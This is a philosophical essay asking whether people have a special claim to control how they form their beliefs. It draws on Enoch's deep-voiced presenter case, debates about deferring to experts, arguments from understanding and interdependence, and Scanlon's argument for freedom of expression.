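# Epistemic autonomy: do people have a special claim to control how they form their beliefs?

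## What it means to control one's own beliefs

Epistemic autonomy is a person's control over how they form, keep and revise their own beliefs. Philosophers have discussed autonomy in general for centuries, and it is central to Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy and John Stuart Mill's liberalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as the capacity to be one's own person, living by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own. But philosophers of knowledge and belief have only recently begun to study epistemic autonomy, as Matheson and Lougheed note in the *Introduction* to their 2022 collection of essays on the subject.

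Most people value control over their own beliefs in some form. Teachers tell students to think for themselves, and readers object to propaganda and slanted reporting. It is less clear whether people have a special claim to this control that others must respect even when they could improve those people's beliefs by taking some of it over.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and evidence is whatever bears on whether it is true. Testimony is what other people say or write about a question, and inquiry is everything a person does to settle it. Someone who finds a mushroom and wonders whether it is safe to eat has started an inquiry. She gets evidence of her own by looking at the gills and the stem, and testimony by reading a field guide and asking an experienced forager. She defers if she then drops her own guess and believes the forager because the forager knows mushrooms better.

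Almost everything people believe about science, history or distant places depends at some point on what others have told them, so the idea of governing one's own beliefs seems odd. Researchers on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* project describe the puzzle as largely one of reconciling this dependence with self-government. The puzzle is partly real, but it also arises partly because philosophers use "epistemic autonomy" to mean at least four different things.

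### Four things called epistemic autonomy

In one use, "epistemic autonomy" means relying only on oneself. Elizabeth Fricker's autonomous person, whom Matheson and Lougheed quote, "takes no one else's word for anything" and accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker thinks any human who seriously tried this would have to be paranoid, badly lacking in cognitive ability or deeply incoherent. John Hardwig, who also equates epistemic autonomy with self-reliance, concludes that pursuing it on every subject would leave him with crude and untested beliefs. People lack the time and ability to check everything, so someone who took nobody's word would know very little.

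A person governs her own inquiry when she decides what to look into, how to look into it and how much of the work to do herself, and one of those decisions can be to hand the question to an expert. Matheson, in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, distinguishes this from independence by comparing a hermit, who depends on nobody, with citizens who draw on what a whole society provides and can direct their lives at least as well. Following Heidi Grasswick, Matheson adds that we learn from others how to reason, and that thinking well often means engaging with their perspectives and answering to them for our conclusions. Carter and Levy go further in their October 2026 book, *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, arguing that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people, tools and technology.

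Control over one's own beliefs comes in degrees. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) treat epistemic autonomy as a cluster of features that a person can have more or less of. These features include both figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason.

A person can govern her inquiry and do it badly, so a third group of writers reserves the term "epistemic autonomy" for an intellectual virtue. Matheson describes two characters who lack it. His Maverick insists on working everything out alone, and so knows little and keeps mistakes that a friend would have caught. His Codependent hands nearly every question to someone else, and even defers about whom to defer to. Someone with the virtue falls between them, relying on others where that is sensible, doing some of the work herself, and caring about the truth throughout. It sounds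 absurd to tell the Maverick to be "more autonomous", even though he lacks the virtue. Matheson replies that the Maverick lacks it because he has too much of the trait of autonomy, a tendency to rely on his own efforts.

In *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives*, Kawall (2024) adds that the virtue of epistemic autonomy requires using methods that reliably lead to knowledge or something else of epistemic value. On his view, someone who sincerely uses tarot cards to find out how many grains of sand lie on the local beach lacks the virtue, however freely she chose the method.

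Finally, controlling one's own beliefs can mean being free from interference in one's inquiry. Matheson separates this freedom from the virtue because it depends on how other people behave, not on the inquirer's character. Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, traces the idea to Mill's remark that the individual is sovereign over "his own body and mind", and to Joel Feinberg's idea of a personal territory where, as he writes of the body, "I, and I alone, decide". Kitsik extends this idea to give competent adults a territory of belief-formation, in which others may not do certain things without their consent.

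Someone can have freedom or virtue without having both. A careful reader in a heavily censored country may have all of Matheson's virtue but very little freedom, while a gullible man in an open society has the freedom but uses it badly. Kawall's tarot reader is also a poor inquirer, but if a neighbour secretly replaced her deck with one that led her to true beliefs, she could still object, and pointing out that she inquired poorly would not obviously answer her. So the sense of autonomy relevant to a claim against other people is control over one's own inquiry and beliefs, whether they are good or bad. Others would owe freedom from interference to a person who had such a claim.

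### Having the last word, and staying true to oneself

Control covers two different values, which the philosopher David Enoch separates with an example in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023; published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2024). A man has a firm policy about food because he wants to stay healthy, be around for the people he loves and finish his work, but he gives in to a fancy dessert. Nobody forces him, so the choice is his own in a legitimate sense, yet it conflicts with what he cares about most. Enoch calls the missing value non-alienation, which means living in line with one's own deep commitments.

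Now the man's son, who knows his father's weakness, takes the dessert away despite his father's protests. This promotes the father's non-alienation, because his evening then fits his own commitments better. But it overrides his sovereignty, Enoch's term for the value of having the final say, in this case over whether he eats the dessert.

Enoch holds that an account of autonomy needs both sovereignty and non-alienation. He credits Daniel Brudney and John Lantos with an earlier version of the distinction in medical ethics. In *Autonomy as Non-alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022), he considers whether one value reduces to the other. He reports that the philosopher Valdman denies that anything like sovereignty has value, which would mean that the son has done nothing to regret.

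The distinction applies fairly easily to belief. Suppose a man has resolved never to believe a medical claim until he has checked it against a good source. He then reads a post about a miracle supplement, finds it thrilling and believes it immediately. He had the final say over what he believed, but his new belief violates his own standards. If his daughter had foreseen this and blocked the website on his phone, she would have brought his beliefs closer to those standards but taken away his final say over what he reads.

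Deferring to others does not by itself violate a person's sovereignty over her beliefs. Enoch points out that a person who takes a belief entirely on someone else's word has still made the final decision, because she chose to rely on that person. But he compares hiding evidence from her to misinforming people about their options or reducing those options, which are standard ways of violating sovereignty over action.

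Kawall draws a similar line between self-governance and what he calls authenticity, and his cases show why non-alienation is not enough for control over one's beliefs. A woman who gives up a degree because the department is hostile to women makes that choice herself, but she loses authenticity because she does not become the kind of knower she wanted to be. In another case, the authorities take an indigenous student from his community and put him in a settler school. At first he feels estranged from everything he learns there, but over the years his interests shift until he sincerely shares the school's outlook and thinks of his former community's methods as backward. His beliefs now fit his commitments very well. If non-alienation were all that mattered, anyone could escape criticism for reshaping a person's beliefs by reshaping their commitments to match. To explain what went wrong, we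 have to ask who had the say as the student's beliefs and commitments changed, which is a question about sovereignty.

### The presenter with the deep voice

Enoch's draft paper on epistemic autonomy, which he circulated with his paper on nudging, contains a case simple enough to test most of the arguments on. Enoch imagines that he gives far too much weight to the opinions of television personalities with deep voices. The most charismatic of them supports the Israeli government's plan to overhaul the courts. A friend knows that the plan is anti-democratic and that the presenter is likely to mislead Enoch about it. The friend cares about the state of Enoch's beliefs, so he keeps Enoch busy while the programme is on.

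The case is useful because it removes the easier objections and leaves one, that the friend decided what Enoch would get to hear without asking him. The friend is right about the politics and about Enoch's weakness, and his motive is kind. No government is involved, and the plan requires no threats or lies, only something like an invitation to dinner. Enoch ends up with better beliefs than he would otherwise have had. Philosophers call what the friend does epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good.

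The case raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The viewer can ask whether his autonomy gives him a reason to think the matter through on his own, even when someone more reliable could tell him the answer. The friend can ask whether the viewer's autonomy is a reason to leave his inquiry alone. Enoch calls these first-person and third-person questions. He doubts that autonomy could ever justify a person in forming a belief by a method that she herself thinks less reliable. But he thinks that keeping the viewer from the programme offends against his autonomy, which gives the friend a reason not to do it, though other reasons may outweigh that one.

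These answers are consistent, as an analogy with property helps show. A man may have no good reason to keep the broken furniture in his garage, but his neighbour may still have a reason not to break in and clear it out. What a person has reason to do with his own things is a separate question from what others may do with them, and the same could be true of his mind.

Enoch is not sure that the friend violates *epistemic* autonomy, because he uses "epistemic" only for questions about which beliefs a given body of evidence justifies. The viewer's autonomy does not change what his evidence supports. But Enoch accepts a broader use of the phrase, for a person's autonomy as a knower, and in that sense the presenter case is a clear example.

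The third-person question is the main one in deciding whether people have a special claim to control their beliefs, because a claim is held against others. The first-person question still matters, because if thinking for oneself had no value at all, a defender of the claim would have to explain what others are supposed to respect.

### Beliefs are not chosen at will

An obvious objection to the idea that people control their beliefs is that nobody can choose what to believe. A woman offered a large sum of money to believe that she is on the Moon could not make herself believe it. If belief is involuntary, people may seem to have no control over it that others could respect or take away.

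Matheson answers with a job application. Sam decides to apply for a job, and the application is fully his own doing. Whether he gets the job is not up to him, and this does nothing to make the application less autonomous. Beliefs, Matheson suggests, are like the hiring decision. They are the outputs of inquiry, and people control them indirectly, through the steps that lead up to them. Kawall's catalogue of the things a person can govern, with some of the ways of losing them, gives an idea of how much this leaves:

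- Attention. A person can usually decide what to dwell on. Someone with an obsessive-compulsive disorder who has to keep checking whether the door is locked has lost part of this control, with nobody else interfering.
- Questions. People choose what to investigate. A community that offers girls no schooling after the age of ten narrows that choice drastically, even if it forbids them nothing.
- Sources. People choose whom to ask and what to read. Religious communities that ban outsiders' books and governments that censor documents interfere here, and so does the friend in the presenter case.
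- Methods. A researcher picks her tests and her equipment, and loses some control if others deny her access to them.
- Revision. People can go back over what they believe and ask whether it holds up. Gaslighting, in which one person works to convince another that her perceptions and memories are groundless, attacks this ability directly, because the victim stops trusting her own judgement of what is reliable.

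Some philosophers reply instead that autonomy concerns what a person accepts, where accepting a claim means having a policy of treating it as given, for instance by using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial, whatever she feels about it. Acceptance is voluntary in a way that belief is not, but Matheson finds the reply too narrow, and he seems right. A prisoner whose guards choose all his reading could be completely free in what he accepts and still have very little say over his intellectual life. Kearl, in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*, challenges the objection itself. On his model, people control their belief-like attitudes through mental planning that responds to reasons, which does not require believing at will.

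The job application example doesn't cover a drug that plants a belief directly, without affecting anyone's reading or reasoning. Such a drug would still take something from its victim, so control over belief seems to involve more than control over inquiry. People can't control their heartbeat by will either, but a stranger who secretly alters someone's heartbeat has still intruded. Feinberg's territory includes things that happen in it without the owner's choosing them. So although people can't simply choose what to believe, that doesn't give anyone else permission to control their beliefs.

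### From a value to a constraint

"Autonomy matters" can express several claims, some much stronger than others, and much of the disagreement about cases like the presenter's arises because writers have different ones in mind.

The weakest claim is that control over one's beliefs is a value, in that it makes a life go better. Enoch assumes this about autonomy in general: other things being equal, a life is better when the person living it is partly its author. But a value can be something to promote, and interfering with a person's control now can sometimes give them more of it later. The friend might argue that a week without the presenter will end the deep voice's influence and leave the viewer more in control of his beliefs from then on, and the claim that control is a value does not by itself rule this out.

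A pro tanto reason is a reason with real weight that other reasons can outweigh. If the viewer's control gives the friend such a reason, she has to justify what she does, however kind her motive, though she may be able to. Kitsik finds a reason of this kind against several well-meant ways of shaping beliefs, and uses courtroom rules to show how modest this finding is. Judges keep some misleading evidence from jurors. Kitsik thinks jurors could reasonably see this as a violation of their sovereignty over their own beliefs and still be unreasonable to conclude that the practice is unjustified all things considered. Even when outweighed, such a reason can require the friend to look for a gentler method, such as warning the viewer about his weakness for deep voices.

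A claim is a moral entitlement against others, who owe it to its holder to act or to refrain from acting. If the viewer has a claim to control his own inquiry, a friend who breaches it without sufficient justification wrongs him, and he has a complaint that a bystander lacks. He can also waive the claim. If he had asked his friend last week to keep him away from that man at any cost, she would not wrong him by inviting the viewer to dinner.

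A constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to a person, even when crossing it would produce more good, including more of what the constraint protects. Suppose the friend could prevent a stranger from tampering with the inquiries of five other people, but only by tampering with the viewer's. If control over belief is merely a value, five people's control outweighs one person's and she should go ahead. If it grounds a constraint, the numbers alone don't decide whether she may, because the viewer is not hers to use in that way. Enoch notes that philosophers typically think of autonomy both as part of a good life and as a source of constraints on intervention, and his paper on nudging deals mostly with the first. A constraint may give way when enough is at stake, and someone who believes in it still has to say how much is enough.

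## Why think for yourself when others know better

On almost any question, somebody else is more likely to have the right answer, so a person who insists on working it out herself usually lowers her chance of believing the truth. This makes it harder to defend the claim that people should control how they form their own beliefs.

In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) gives the example of Luna, whose friend Cora, a chemist, tells her that caffeine has the formula C₈H₁₀N₄O₂. Luna could try to derive the formula from her own measurements, but she knows she would probably bungle them. If she then agrees with Cora, she has wasted her time, and if she disagrees, she has almost certainly made a mistake. John Hardwig, whom Matheson quotes, concludes that where expert opinion is available "one ought not to make up one's own mind" without first becoming an expert.

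People sometimes have to think for themselves because there is no time to ask, no experts exist, or an outsider can't tell who the experts are. Matheson sets those cases aside. His puzzle is about a novice who knows who the experts are and what they think. If the experts agree, she can believe what they believe. If they are badly split, deferring to them means suspending judgement, since a novice is unlikely to settle a question that the experts couldn't.

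In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén states the puzzle in a way that applies to experts too. Suppose a person could effortlessly learn the opinion of someone she considers at least as reliable as herself. What reason to do with truth, knowledge or understanding could she have for evaluating the question herself? Some philosophers reply that she has none. Michael Huemer argues that critical thinking is irresponsible because it is less reliable than alternatives such as asking experts. Dellsén objects that such replies don't explain why people have evolved to think things through and to admire others who do. But these habits might have spread because they are useful in other ways, so his objection doesn't refute Huemer.

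### Choosing a partner and checking a theorem

Enoch uses the puzzle to argue that autonomy has no purely epistemic value. He makes this argument in the 2023 draft that contains the presenter case. He described that draft as "very much work in progress", so he may no longer accept every part of the argument.

Enoch begins with choices. He would happily let someone else pick his retirement savings plan, because all he wants is a good plan. But it matters to him that he chooses his own romantic partner, even if his mother would choose better. This needn't matter more than everything else, and he allows that it might be worth handing over the decision for a guarantee of "eternal romantic bliss". Still, people can sensibly accept a somewhat worse result to make such a choice themselves.

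Suppose someone works on a mathematical formula and concludes that it is a theorem, meaning that it can be proved. A colleague whom she knows to be much better at mathematics tells her that it isn't. Enoch says that the importance she places on thinking for herself wouldn't justify keeping her own answer. He compares her to someone who judges the temperature of a liquid by dipping a finger in it while ignoring a thermometer that she knows to be more accurate. If she happened to be right, she would be lucky, and she still wouldn't know that the formula was a theorem.

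Wanting to reason in one's own style doesn't justify dismissing someone who knows better, either. Enoch imagines Bas, who is deeply committed to rejecting inference to the best explanation, which means believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. Gil uses it all the time, and Bas recognises that Gil is more reliable than he is about politics. Bas can't reasonably think that Gil is probably right and then disbelieve him because Gil's reasoning isn't his style.

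Enoch denies only that autonomy can justify a belief. He accepts that there can be other reasons to work through a proof, such as practice, and he thinks a whole life without any thinking for oneself would be poorer. He suspects that people resist his conclusion about political questions because they rightly fear deferring to the powerful, although the puzzle is about deferring to people who are reliable. The mathematical case may seem much clearer because politicians rarely care which theorems people believe.

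### Why belief might differ from choice

It is odd that autonomy should matter in choosing a partner and count for nothing in judging a theorem, and Enoch tries several explanations.

Some considerations in favour of a belief have no bearing on whether it is true. The standard example is Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet. Even if it succeeds, it provides no evidence that God exists. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for belief. "It is important to me to think for myself" looks like a reason of the same kind, because it doesn't help show that, for example, a formula is a theorem. Enoch connects this with the fact that someone deciding whether to believe a claim normally just asks whether it is true, and her autonomy is irrelevant to that. Choosing a partner, by contrast, isn't just a question of fact. But a defender of epistemic autonomy could deny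 that this reason is of the wrong kind, and Enoch admits that classifying it that way comes close to restating what he set out to explain.

Enoch also considers whether refusing to defer makes a person incoherent. Someone who rejects her expert colleague's view of the Israeli court reforms would have to think something like "The reforms are not anti-democratic, but it's more likely that they are." A woman who picks one suitor while admitting that her mother's candidate is probably the better match avoids this problem, because she can coherently prefer a suitor she chose herself to one her mother chose for her. As Enoch recognizes, this works only because she already gives weight to choosing for herself. It therefore leaves open the original question of why she can do that with suitors but not with beliefs.

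Enoch makes more progress by considering how many values bear on a choice, an idea he takes from the political philosopher Joseph Raz. People can be good partners in many different ways, with no common scale for ranking them, and even the worse choice usually has some merit. That leaves room for the chooser to decide. Beliefs, judged purely as beliefs, can be good in far fewer ways. They can be true, avoid error, and perhaps be accurate or contribute to understanding. A false belief about a theorem has almost none of these merits.

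If this explanation is right, autonomy should have some role in belief where epistemic values do conflict, and Enoch thinks it may. A cautious person believes very little and is seldom wrong, while a bolder one believes more truths but also makes more mistakes. Within limits, neither policy seems better, so how much risk to take could be a matter of personal style. Even here, though, the two people differ over how to pursue truth well, and neither gives up truth for the sake of autonomy.

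Enoch's last suggestion is that autonomy may be what the social theorist Jon Elster calls essentially a by-product, a state people can reach only while aiming at something else. Sleep is an example, since trying hard to fall asleep keeps people awake. Enoch compares autonomy with excellence, which people achieve by doing other things excellently. Someone who investigates a question carefully because she wants the answer may live up to an ideal of autonomy, but if she discounts good evidence *in order to be* autonomous, she makes a fetish of it. So epistemic autonomy could have value without giving the believer a reason to ignore a better source. Enoch finds the idea promising, but he is much less confident that shaping one's own beliefs is valuable in itself than that shaping one's own life is.

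He admits that he has only a mixture of partial explanations for his verdict on the theorem. But the verdict doesn't depend on a neat explanation, and it is hard to reject, because wanting to think for yourself can't make a bad proof valid. This leaves open whether thinking for yourself is good for anything besides deciding whom to believe.

### What nobody can hand over

The most popular answer is that thinking for yourself gives you understanding. A person can quickly learn a fact from someone else, but according to Linda Zagzebski, whom Matheson quotes, "we can only get understanding on our own". Matheson's example is Dana, a student who is learning De Morgan's rule in logic. One form of the rule lets her infer "not both A and B" from "either not A or not B", and vice versa. Her professor has told her that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood, and she believes him and arguably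 knows that he is right. Then one night, after more thought, she sees why the rule holds, and so comes to understand what she already believed.

Philosophers have said this kind of thing for a long time. In Plato's *Alcibiades*, Socrates advises the young Alcibiades not to believe anyone who tells him that just things are beneficial unless he hears himself say it. Coope (2019), in *Free to think?*, observes that Michael Gove gave British voters weirdly similar advice during the 2016 Brexit campaign, when he asked them to trust themselves instead of the economists. She looks at what two ancient admirers of Socrates made of the advice. One is Olympiodorus, a Platonist of the sixth century AD, who says that a person who merely takes in other people's arguments is like a "lifeless vessel" filled with water from outside. Ask someone who has really learned that the soul is immortal, and he will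 try to produce a demonstration instead of reporting that Plato and Aristotle thought so. (Olympiodorus backs up this warning against relying on authority by citing two authorities, Plato and his own teacher Ammonius.)

Coope explains why such understanding has to come from within. On the view that Olympiodorus takes from Aristotle, understanding a fact consists of two abilities, inferring it from other facts and seeing how they explain it. Someone may accept on an astronomer's word that stars shine because of nuclear fusion in their cores and still have no idea how fusion produces light. Telling her again that fusion is the explanation wouldn't help, because she has to see the connection herself.

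Dellsén accepts that people have to grasp such connections for themselves but denies that this requires epistemic autonomy, by which he means critically evaluating whether claims are true. He gives the example of understanding how COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. A student could learn from her teacher how the basic reproduction number, roughly the number of people each infected person infects in a population without immunity, depends on how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered. She could learn to do the derivation and see how the parts of the teacher's model are connected without asking whether the model is correct.

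He seems right about epidemics, where a person can master a model without checking it against the world. His view is harder to defend for logic. When Dana sees why "not both A and B" amounts to "either not A or not B", she has also seen for herself that the rule is sound, and it is hard to find anything she has left unevaluated. So the argument from understanding is strongest for subjects like logic and mathematics, and perhaps ethics, where seeing why something is true is nearly the same as seeing that it is true.

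Even there, it gives nobody a reason to overrule an expert. Dana kept believing her professor while she thought the rule through. Matheson says his arguments apply only to *mere* deference, which is taking someone's word without thinking any further. A person can defer about what is true and then think about why it is true, so Matheson's view is compatible with Enoch's.

Coope finds a gap in Olympiodorus's answer too. Socrates gives his advice just after arguing that Alcibiades doesn't understand justice. If thinking for oneself matters because it leads to understanding, it's unclear what Alcibiades gains by trying and failing. Matheson's example of Pam gives at least part of an answer. Pam is a philosophy student who spends a summer studying what makes someone the same person over time. Professional philosophers are so divided about this that she can't justifiably believe the view she likes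 best. But she learns the main arguments, objections and thought experiments, and she understands the debate much better than if she had just noted that the experts disagree. Trying and failing to answer a question can also teach people something about their own limits.

Matheson also claims a more practical benefit, that looking into the evidence yourself can help you judge whether new information should change your mind. Suppose Bill believes, on a reliable person's word, that butter is healthier than margarine, and then hears that a certain group of studies was seriously flawed. He doesn't know whether his informant relied on them, so he can't tell whether he should now doubt what she told him. Had he looked into the evidence himself, he might have known. Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, doubts that this holds in general. He imagines two people who believe that human-caused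 climate change is a serious threat, one because of her own research and the other because an expert said so. Someone tells them both that natural sources emit far more carbon dioxide than people do. The amateur researcher may never have come across this point or know how to answer it. The other can set it aside, because climate scientists have surely taken it into account. Which of them copes better probably depends on how good the research was, but for most novices on most subjects, relying on experts, as Levy favours, looks safer.

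Insisting on seeing the evidence can also be a fault. If Matheson's partner says the dogs have been fed and Matheson refuses to believe it until he has checked, he treats his partner as dishonest or incompetent without reason. The fault is worse when a colleague reports sexual harassment and the listener gives equal weight to his own experiences with the man she accuses.

### Experts who copy one another

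Dellsén thinks the best reason to think for oneself is that it helps other people. Most of us have to rely on what experts agree about, and their agreement is better evidence if each of them reached the conclusion independently.

Suppose a layperson initially thinks that a theory is as likely to be true as false, and that each of three experts has an 80 per cent chance of judging it correctly. One expert's approval makes the odds four to one in the theory's favour. If all three approve it independently, the odds multiply to 64 to one, and the theory is more than 98 per cent likely to be true. But if two of them just copied the first, the probability stays at 80 per cent. Dellsén applies the same reasoning to the 97 per cent consensus among climate scientists that human activity contributes to global warming. If thousands of them had simply taken the word of a few powerful colleagues, the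 public would learn no more from the size of the consensus than from those colleagues' own announcement. The consensus is stronger evidence than that because so many of the scientists evaluated the question for themselves.

He prefers this to a Mill-inspired answer, that independent thinkers disagree with each other and their disagreement drives the search for truth. But a community can have as much disagreement as possible with only two independent thinkers, if half of the others copy one and half copy the other. Disagreement can also hold a science back. German research on vision was stuck for decades in a dispute between the followers of Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering over how much of spatial vision is inborn, and neither side took the available compromises seriously. The dispute faded around the 1920s, when Hering and his keenest followers reached the end of their careers.

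Dellsén's argument applies only to people whom others consult as experts. It also depends on laypeople deferring to them, since a reliable consensus would otherwise be no use to laypeople. Enoch would add that a more reliable consensus is an instrumental benefit and doesn't make the expert's own belief any better justified. An expert could provide most of that benefit by publishing her independent assessment while privately believing the majority. So Dellsén gives climate scientists a good reason not to copy each other, but he gives a man watching television at home little reason to think for himself.

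### Thinking with others and answering for oneself

Levy would drop the ideal of intellectual autonomy altogether. He imagines a planet like Earth, except that its philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", which means refusing to listen to people. When visitors object, the philosophers explain that the virtue is refusing to listen in the right way, at the right time and to the right degree, and that it often calls for listening respectfully. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name. Philosophers who recommend it add that an autonomous thinker relies on others most of the time, and he asks why anyone should name the virtue after the exception.

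Levy thinks the name does harm. Conspiracy theorists tell people to "do your own research", and it is awkward to argue with them while defending a virtue that seems to recommend the same thing. He notes that people who mock the slogan usually complain that its users haven't really done any research, which suggests that even the critics share the ideal.

Levy would replace autonomy with *intellectual interdependence*, a term he borrows from Heather Battaly, who treats interdependence and autonomy as separate virtues. Battaly describes someone who forms a firm belief about whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe, a question on which nobody is currently reliable. She says this person thinks for herself too much. Levy replies that the problem is too little reliance on others, because only experts could tell a layperson that nobody knows. He concedes that groups sometimes benefit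 from stubborn members, but points out that scientists get this benefit through institutions such as peer review, where dissent is itself a way of thinking with others.

This is a persuasive account of how to think well, but it concerns which character trait to admire. Levy says that autonomy in debates about informed consent or politics may be something else entirely. Even if a patient depends on her doctors for everything she believes about her illness, they still need her permission to operate. Similarly, a person who does all her thinking with others could object if one of them secretly chose who the others were.

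Cicero, the other ancient author Coope discusses, would say that such a person has a kind of freedom, even if they are not an independent thinker. He belonged to the Academic sceptics, who trained themselves to argue both sides of every question so that no inconclusive argument would fully convince them. He boasted that only sceptics were free to contradict what they had said before. When someone pointed out that he had defended an incompatible view in another book, he replied that other philosophers might have to worry about that but "we live in the moment".

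Coope thinks the sceptic gives up too much for this freedom. The sceptic avoids being deceived but misses many truths. She also never commits herself to a view, so nobody can hold her to what she has said, and arguing with her gets nowhere. In Plato's dialogues the sophists talk like this, whereas Socrates insists that he always says the same things.

In *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, Tanesini bases her account of autonomy on the responsibility that Cicero was glad to escape. She holds that people are autonomous if they are answerable for their beliefs, meaning they can weigh the reasons for and against them and seriously consider alternatives. This doesn't require independence, since a woman who believes something purely on a friend's word is still answerable for it as long as she could consider reasons not to trust him. But a guru's follower isn't answerable for her beliefs if indoctrination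 has left her unable to imagine that he might be wrong, even if she can repeat his arguments fluently.

Tanesini grants that an answerable person may be careless, prejudiced or wrong, but she argues that answerability is valuable because it allows people to be informants and not just sources of information. A teacher who sees a student arrive late and covered in sweat can infer that he has been running, but the student hasn't told her anything. Tanesini adopts Richard Moran's view that to tell someone something is to give an assurance and take responsibility for its truth. Telling also requires a listener who treats the speaker as answerable. In a case that Tanesini takes from Miranda Fricker, Marge Sherwood says that Tom Ripley killed her boyfriend, and the boyfriend's father dismisses this as female intuition. He treats her as someone who can't have evidence, rather than judging her evidence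 to be weak. People who are often treated this way may lose confidence in their own judgement and eventually stop using it.

Levy replies to Tanesini that people who think interdependently are just as answerable for what they believe. That seems true, but Tanesini doesn't need to deny it, because on her account trusting others is compatible with autonomy. Her own contribution is the claim that a person's standing as a thinker doesn't depend on how well they think. The viewer in the presenter case is biased, but as long as he can take in reasons to distrust the presenter, he is still answerable for what he believes, and his friend can still talk to him about it.

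### The friend's reason to hold back

Instead, the friend distracts the viewer. Enoch thinks the viewer's autonomy can count as a reason against distracting him without conflicting with Enoch's view of the theorem. His attempts to explain that view help to show why he is right.

Autonomy can be a reason for the friend not to interfere even if, as he suggested, it's the wrong kind of reason for a belief because it isn't evidence. The friend is deciding whether to keep a man away from his television, and a reason for action needn't be evidence of anything. The friend can coherently think, "He would have truer beliefs if I distracted him, but I'm not going to." That is more like choosing the second-best suitor than like believing a claim while thinking it probably false. The decision also involves several values, including the accuracy of the viewer's beliefs, his say over what he watches and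 the honesty of the friendship, whereas belief lacks that range of values. And if autonomy is a by-product, that limits only what people can achieve by aiming at their own. Other people can still have a reason to protect it, just as neighbours have a reason to keep the noise down even though nobody falls asleep by trying hard.

The two cases also differ in what each person knows. The woman with the formula knows that her colleague is the better mathematician, which is why it is irrational for her to hold out. The viewer doesn't know that his friend is the better judge. As far as he can tell, he should trust the man with the deep voice. By Enoch's argument, people should follow the source that they themselves recognise as more reliable. It doesn't follow that whoever is in fact more reliable may take charge of them. If the friend had said, "Don't trust him on this, ask a constitutional lawyer",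 the viewer could have deferred to the lawyer, or ignored the advice and made a mistake, but the decision would have been his.

A critic could still ask what the friend is respecting if the viewer gets no closer to the truth by thinking for himself. The best answer is that inquiry consists largely of actions, such as choosing what to watch, whom to ask and when to stop looking. These choices are part of a person's life, so if it is good for people to be part-authors of their lives, as Enoch believes, it is plausibly good for them to have a part in making these choices. The value at stake is then practical and not purely epistemic.

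On most subjects, people aren't the best judges of what to believe, and in this case the friend knows the viewer isn't. So people's claim to have their inquiries left alone can't rest on their being the best judges. Anyone who defends the viewer's claim has to accept that respecting it will sometimes leave him with false beliefs that a little interference would have prevented. Enoch gives a reason against interfering, but it would take a further argument to establish a constraint against it.

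## Arguments from freedom of speech

Suppose a later Israeli government that opposes the court plan bans the deep-voiced presenter's programme because he would mislead viewers about the plan. The officials may be right about the plan and sincerely worried about people's beliefs. Many people who would forgive the friend for distracting the viewer would still think the ban wrong, however much good it did. Theorists of free speech have tried to explain this reaction, and some of their explanations include the constraint missing from Enoch's argument.

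Arguments from freedom of speech usually start from the claim that censorship insults the audience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes censorship as treating adults like children who can't make up their own minds. Some writers think the insult lies in disrespecting people's basic capacities. Others hold that a state must always treat its citizens as entitled to decide what to believe, whether or not they decide well.

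### Scanlon's argument from legitimate authority

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the second idea in a 1972 paper, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*. He wanted to know why the law should protect speech even when it causes harms that would justify punishing other conduct. The lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012), lay out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

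1. A government is legitimate only if its citizens could recognise its authority while still regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational.
2. People who regard themselves as autonomous must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action.
3. If a citizen let the state keep opinions from her to protect her from false beliefs, she would give it the right to remove the grounds she needs for an independent judgement. She can't do that and still see herself as sovereign.
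4. So a legitimate government has no authority to restrict speech for that reason.

Scanlon called his conclusion the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill. It excludes two kinds of harm as justifications for legal restrictions on expression. One is the harm of coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone expressed. The other is harm from what people do as a result of the expression, if it contributed only by leading them to think the action worth performing. If a pamphlet convinces a reader that he should burn down a tax office, the state may punish him for arson, but it can't cite the arson as a reason to ban the pamphlet.

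The principle limits the state's reasons for restricting speech but doesn't protect any particular speech. Police can stop a rally that blocks traffic, or stop someone from shouting where the noise could start an avalanche, since that harm doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Scanlon would even let the state suppress a recipe for homemade nerve gas, because a recipe gives people the means to do harm but no reason to do it. The distinction between means and reasons is hard to apply. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the example of someone who tells a bank robber that a certain bank has lax security. This gives the robber a means of robbing the bank and arguably a reason to pick it.

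### Where the argument is weak

The first premise makes legitimacy depend on how citizens can see themselves, and the MIT OpenCourseWare notes point out that Scanlon doesn't defend this premise. Someone who thinks governments earn their authority by keeping people safe and treating them fairly could accept a small amount of carefully targeted censorship.

The premise also affects what Scanlon can conclude. He says that his argument rests on a limit to state authority "rather than on a right of individuals". In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, Scanlon adds that it would be "a long step" from there to a right that is violated whenever someone lacks information she needs for a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts this in the terms of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who distinguished immunities from claims. If I have an immunity,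 you lack a certain power over me. On Scanlon's account, a censor is like a judge who rules on a case outside her jurisdiction. She has exceeded her powers, but this alone doesn't show that she has wronged the parties. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't give people the claim that a defender of epistemic autonomy wants.

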